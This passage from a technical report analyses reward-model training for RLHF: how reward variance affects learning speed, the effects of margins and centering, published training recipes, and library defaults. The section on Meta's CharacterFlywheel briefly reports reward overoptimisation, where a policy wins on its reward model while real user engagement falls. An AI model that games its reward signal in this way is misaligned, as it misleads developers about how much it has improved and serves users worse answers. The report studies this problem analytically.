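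A simplified policy shows why this slows learning. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible answer $y$ and turns these numbers into probabilities $\pi(y)$ with the softmax function. The slope of the average reward with respect to one of these numbers is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score for the prompt. If two answers each have a probability of one half and score 1 and −1, the slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. If they score 0.1 and −0.1, the slopes are only 0.05 and −0.05. A terrible answer that the policy almost never writes adds next to nothing, however low its score.

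Squaring and adding the slopes gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}(r),$$

because a probability is never smaller than its own square. The length of the whole gradient therefore can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for real language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −⅓. Cutting the variance to an eighth would thus double this minimum time. The result is only a lower bound, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, and it certainly doesn't guarantee learning the right thing.

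A simulation experiment used ArmoRM as the reference reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from an existing dataset. Another model was a flattened copy of the reference, which ranked answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. All the models were normalised to the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
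|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Reference | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened reference | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the flattened reference gained true reward much more slowly than those trained on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than the reference itself. With longer training, however, policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence.

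Across the five trained models and the flattened reference, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. With only six models, the first correlation is barely significant at the 5% level and the second is not significant. The five trained models rank in the same order by reward variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so their results alone can't show which of the two mattered. The support for variance therefore comes mainly from the theorem and the flattened reference.

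Variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest RewardBench score, at 65.4. Its score rose more during training than any other reward model's, but the policies trained against it didn't reach the highest true reward. Differences in variance might also help explain why Malik and colleagues found that shared lineage between the reward model and the policy matters, although the reason could instead be that reward models are less accurate on an unfamiliar policy's answers.

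### What spread implies for margins

Margins widen the gaps between scores, but wider gaps don't necessarily speed up learning. Razin and colleagues suggest training with larger margins as a possible way to raise reward variance, but they did not test it. They did try multiplying all the scores by a constant, and in preliminary experiments this didn't change the pattern of results. When the true gradient is small, sampling noise can dominate its estimate, and multiplying the scores amplifies both the gradient and the noise.

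A constant margin also mostly changes the scale of the scores, so it would probably help no more than multiplying them would. Graded margins change the relative sizes of gaps, which could help or hurt. Suppose the plain loss gives clear pairs a gap of 4 and close pairs a gap of 1, and margins of 3 and 0 turn these into 7 and 1. If the developer then rescales the scores to bring the gap for clear pairs back to 4, the gap for close pairs falls to 0.57. If a policy still writes a mixture of good and bad answers, its scores would be more spread out relative to the gaps between its close pairs. If its answers are all fairly similar, its scores would be less spread out, with a variance about a third as large as before.

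Group standardisation, as in GRPO, would hide most of this effect. It would also give differences between nearly equal answers as much weight as differences between good and bad ones, even when the small differences are mostly noise.

MetaRM, another method from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, increases the spread more directly. At each training step, it samples several answers per prompt from the current policy and temporarily adjusts the reward model so that their scores differ more. It then calculates the gradient of the ordinary preference loss for the adjusted model and applies it to the original weights. The temporary adjustment uses no information about which answers are better, so the reward model can learn this only from the preference pairs.

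In human comparisons with ordinary PPO, the MetaRM policy won 67% and lost 5% on helpfulness, won 58% and lost 18% on harmlessness, and won 54% and lost 27% on summaries. These figures come from the best of several rounds, each of which fitted a new reward model to the latest policy. Ordinary PPO had no such repeated updating, so the results don't isolate the effect of spread. Results also declined after the third round on dialogue and the fourth on summaries.

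A wider spread in reward scores is useful only between answers that differ in quality. RewardBench 2 tests this with questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Running this test on reward models trained with and without margins would show whether the margin adds useful separation or just strengthens arbitrary preferences.

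### What spread implies for centering

Reward variance is measured around each prompt's average score, so adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change it. To the extent that centering only shifts scores in this way, it does not change how fast the policy learns with exact gradients. Its side effects on the gaps between scores could change the variance, but no derivation establishes the direction.

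Centering can still matter if the developer normalises the scores across prompts. Suppose scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the offsets of different prompts have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation across all prompts is then $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or about 2.24. Dividing the scores by this reduces the variance within each prompt from 1 to 0.2. If centering had removed the offsets first, that variance would have stayed at 1.

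With the same KL penalty, the policy trained on centered scores would move further from its starting point, but dividing the penalty's weight by 2.24 would have the same effect without centering.

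## Published training recipes and library defaults

Few studies have trained policies against reward models that differ in only one of these techniques. Developers still had to choose among the techniques, and their reports, software and textbooks show their choices, though they don't always give the reasons.

### Why Meta dropped its margin

Llama 2 is the usual precedent for adding a margin to the reward model's loss. But according to Lambert, Meta removed the term for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished after scaling. He gives no figures for how much they diminished.

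A margin may matter less as a dataset grows because the consistency of the labels in a large dataset provides much of the same information as human grades of preference strength. If annotators prefer one type of answer to another in 95% of pairs, the plain loss is lowest at a score gap of 2.94. If they split 55 to 45, it is lowest at 0.20. The model needs many similar pairs to learn this difference from wins and losses alone, whereas a grade gives some indication of preference strength for every pair. If this explanation is right, a team with a few thousand graded pairs might still benefit from a margin that makes no visible difference to a team with millions.

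The margin may also have kept helping by an amount too small to measure. Suppose that reward models with and without a margin disagree on one test pair in ten. With 16,000 test pairs, a gain of 0.5 points, the average that Meta found with small margins for Llama 2, is two standard errors. A gain of 0.1 points would need 400,000 pairs to reach the same threshold. Dropping a term with no measurable benefit is reasonable because it simplifies the loss, but it isn't evidence that margins do harm.

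### The plain loss in recent recipes

Two more recipes use the plain Bradley-Terry loss. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a much smaller system. The table compares them with recipes from earlier sections.

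| Recipe | Year | Choice for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Soft margin based on human grades |
| Llama 3, according to Lambert | 2024 | No margin |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Loss weighted by human grades |
| Skywork-Reward | 2024 | Plain loss |
| BaseReward | 2025 | No centering penalty, two-layer head |
| Nie and colleagues | 2026 | Plain loss |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* | 2026 | Plain loss, one linear head |

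These seven recipes are not a representative sample, and their choices are not independent. Three come from Meta, and the 2026 system starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. The choices in HelpSteer2-Preference, Skywork-Reward and BaseReward are stronger evidence because their developers published accuracy tests of the alternatives.

The small-scale recipe handles the reward's arbitrary zero point without changing the loss. The researchers report reward differences separately for each configuration, which cancels any constant offset, and use one shared reward model to compare policies. For evaluation, this is simpler than centering and can't affect the ranking of answers.

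### A plain loss in production

Nie and colleagues, a large team, built their system without most of the techniques in this report. They trained two preference models, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One is an ordinary reward model that scores each answer separately. The other reads two answers together and predicts which is better, so it can't score a single answer. They used the ordinary model to guide reinforcement learning and both models to evaluate the result.

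As with an ensemble, a policy that exploits a quirk of one model may not score highly on the other. However, both models were trained on the same preferences and started from the same network, so they probably share many errors. The team filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in features such as length or the number of emojis, to prevent some of these errors.

The team also trained separate models to predict user reactions instead of adding attribute heads. Most of these models had 8 billion parameters. They predicted five signals, including whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs up. In the end the team used only these two predictions, and only to select data for fine-tuning. User reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering, and one advantage of separate models is that noisy labels can't distort the network that predicts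 preferences.

#### Where the free zero point could matter

To select fine-tuning data, Nie and colleagues generate several answers to a prompt, take the one with the highest score, and keep it only if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. Prompt-specific offsets can therefore change which answers are kept. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the best answers to two prompts are equally good, so that both would score 1 without offsets. If the offsets are 1.5 and −1.5, the scores become 2.5 and −0.5, and only the first answer passes. The published loss has no term to prevent this, although the network may in practice learn similar offsets for similar prompts.

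The team also looks for prompts on which the policy needs more training, choosing those whose answers have low scores or scores that vary widely. The offset affects only the low-score criterion. Centering would not clearly improve that criterion, because it pulls pairs of poor answers towards the same average as pairs of good ones and could therefore hide the weakness the team wants to find.

The offset probably cancels during reinforcement learning itself, because the team uses a variant of GRPO.

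#### Overoptimisation despite careful monitoring

The plain loss did not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model preferred the twelfth version's answers to the old policy's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When Meta deployed this version, its measure of how many users engaged rose by only 0.05%, and its measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

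Milder signs of the same problem appeared before the public launch. Human judges preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. A developer who relied on the reward model alone would have considerably overestimated how fast the policy was improving.

Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new model. So a plain loss can support repeated gains in engagement in a large product. These tests don't show whether a margin or centering would have helped, because each new version also came with new data.

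### Library defaults

Most developers outside the largest companies train reward models with existing software, so a library's default settings can influence practice as much as research does. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, supports both margins and centering as optional features. According to its April 2025 documentation, developers add a margin by including an extra column in the dataset. Centering is off by default, with a recommended weight of 0.01 when it is turned on. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists version 1.10.0 as the stable release in 2026, so some of these settings may have changed.

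EasyDeL, another open-source training library, has a default centering weight of 0.1, according to its guide, *Reward Model Training*. A developer who switches from TRL to EasyDeL and accepts the defaults goes from no centering to ten times the weight that Hugging Face recommends. The guide explains that centering stops the model from giving overly positive or negative scores to all inputs, but it cites no test of the 0.1 value. Hugging Face refers readers to results in a code contribution. In BaseReward's experiments, accuracy generally fell as the weight rose to 0.1, which is a reason for caution about EasyDeL's default.

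The difference between these weights can also affect the size of the scores. When annotators always rank three answers in the same order, a weight of 0.01 gives optimal scores of about 2.9, 0 and −2.9, as calculated earlier. If EasyDeL uses the same penalty as TRL, its default weight gives about 1.35, 0 and −1.35. The ranking stays the same, but the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the best answer to the middle one falls from about 95% to 79%.

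The example code for TRL's margin option sets the margin to the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's rating. The largest possible margin is 4 with ratings from 0 to 4, and 9 with ratings from 1 to 10. For a pair with a margin of 9, the loss pushes the two answers apart with at least half its maximum strength until the gap between their reward scores reaches 9, when the predicted preference is 99.99%. The same code can therefore have very different effects on datasets with different rating scales, so developers should choose a multiplier for the ratings instead of using them as they are.

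The ordinary training settings may matter more than either option. Lambert writes that most developers train reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, but TRL's default in April 2025 was three epochs, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. EasyDeL's example also uses three epochs, but with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, fifty times lower. TRL's values look like general-purpose settings not tuned for reward models. A researcher who compares a new technique with a plain model trained with such defaults may be measuring how well the technique limits overfitting.

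### What two textbooks recommend

Lambert is cautious about changes to the standard loss. He presents the margin as one way to use graded preferences, but says it "has not converged as a standard practice" and that the most common approach is to discard the grades and record only which answer was preferred. His evidence is Meta's reversal on the margin, which supports his caution but comes from one company.

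He gives more attention to a different weight, which InstructGPT used for rankings of several answers. A prompt with nine ranked answers yields six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, so without an adjustment it would have six times the influence. Ouyang and colleagues therefore divided each pair's loss by the number of pairs for its prompt. They also kept all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch, because shuffling them across the dataset led to overfitting. This weight corrects for how the developers collected the data and doesn't depend on how strong a preference was.

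Lambert's history of outcome reward models, which predict whether a solution is correct, includes another example of an auxiliary text objective. The model introduced with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, was trained to predict both correctness and text. Later work dropped the text objective, and joint training did not become the default. This suggests that developers could do without it, but does not show that they found it unhelpful. The result also might not apply to preference models, because outcome models learn from correctness labels rather than comparisons.

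*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends both margins and centering in its chapter on reward models, but cites no experiments for either. It uses the name "margin loss" for both the soft margin and the hinge loss, and describes the soft margin as ensuring a minimum gap, although only the hinge loss sets one as a target. In a code example, the comment "Margin loss" appears above the line that turns on centering, so a reader who copied the code could think they had added a margin when they had added a centering penalty.

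The book also confuses two kinds of centering. It defines centering as subtracting the current policy's average score for a prompt, much as GRPO and RLOO already do, but then says that TRL implements this through the centering weight. That weight controls a penalty based on the average score of the recorded pairs, which can't adjust as the policy changes. If the policy's average score for a prompt later rises to 2, subtraction brings it back to 0, but a reward model trained with the penalty leaves it at 2.

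The same chapter claims that models trained on whole rankings learn an absolute scale, unlike models trained on pairs. The method it describes, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer. Adding a constant $C$ to every score leaves the probability of each choice unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{r_i+C}}{\sum_j e^{r_j+C}}=\frac{e^{C}e^{r_i}}{e^{C}\sum_j e^{r_j}}=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

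Rankings may contain more information than separate pairs, but they don't fix the zero point.

For multiple objectives, the book suggests separate reward functions, whereas ArmoRM uses several heads on one network. One option the book gives is to standardise each reward within a group of answers, as GRPO does, before adding them together, so the rewards don't need centering first. For a learned reward model, the book recommends a single linear head.

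### What adoption can and cannot show

A finished system shows that its techniques are practical, but not that each of them helped. Selective reporting makes this harder to judge. Suppose a team tries five changes that have no real effect, compares each with the same baseline on 3,000 test pairs, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.6 points and the models' errors are independent, the winner will seem to improve accuracy by about half a point on average. Many published gains from changes to the loss are no larger than this. Readers can't correct for the other four attempts if the report mentions only the winning change.

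A technique's absence from a recipe is also weak evidence against it. A team may leave out margins because its annotators don't grade their preferences, or leave out centering because its reinforcement learning algorithm already removes the offset. Readers can infer little from either decision about the effect of margins where grades are available, or of centering where the zero point matters.

Production systems could provide much better evidence. Nie and colleagues switched from an online version of DPO to GRPO after A/B tests showed higher engagement with GRPO. A team with similar resources could train two reward models on the same data with only one change to the loss, tune the KL penalty separately for each, and compare the resulting policies in A/B tests. It would also need to measure answer quality, since users can spend more time with a model without getting better answers.
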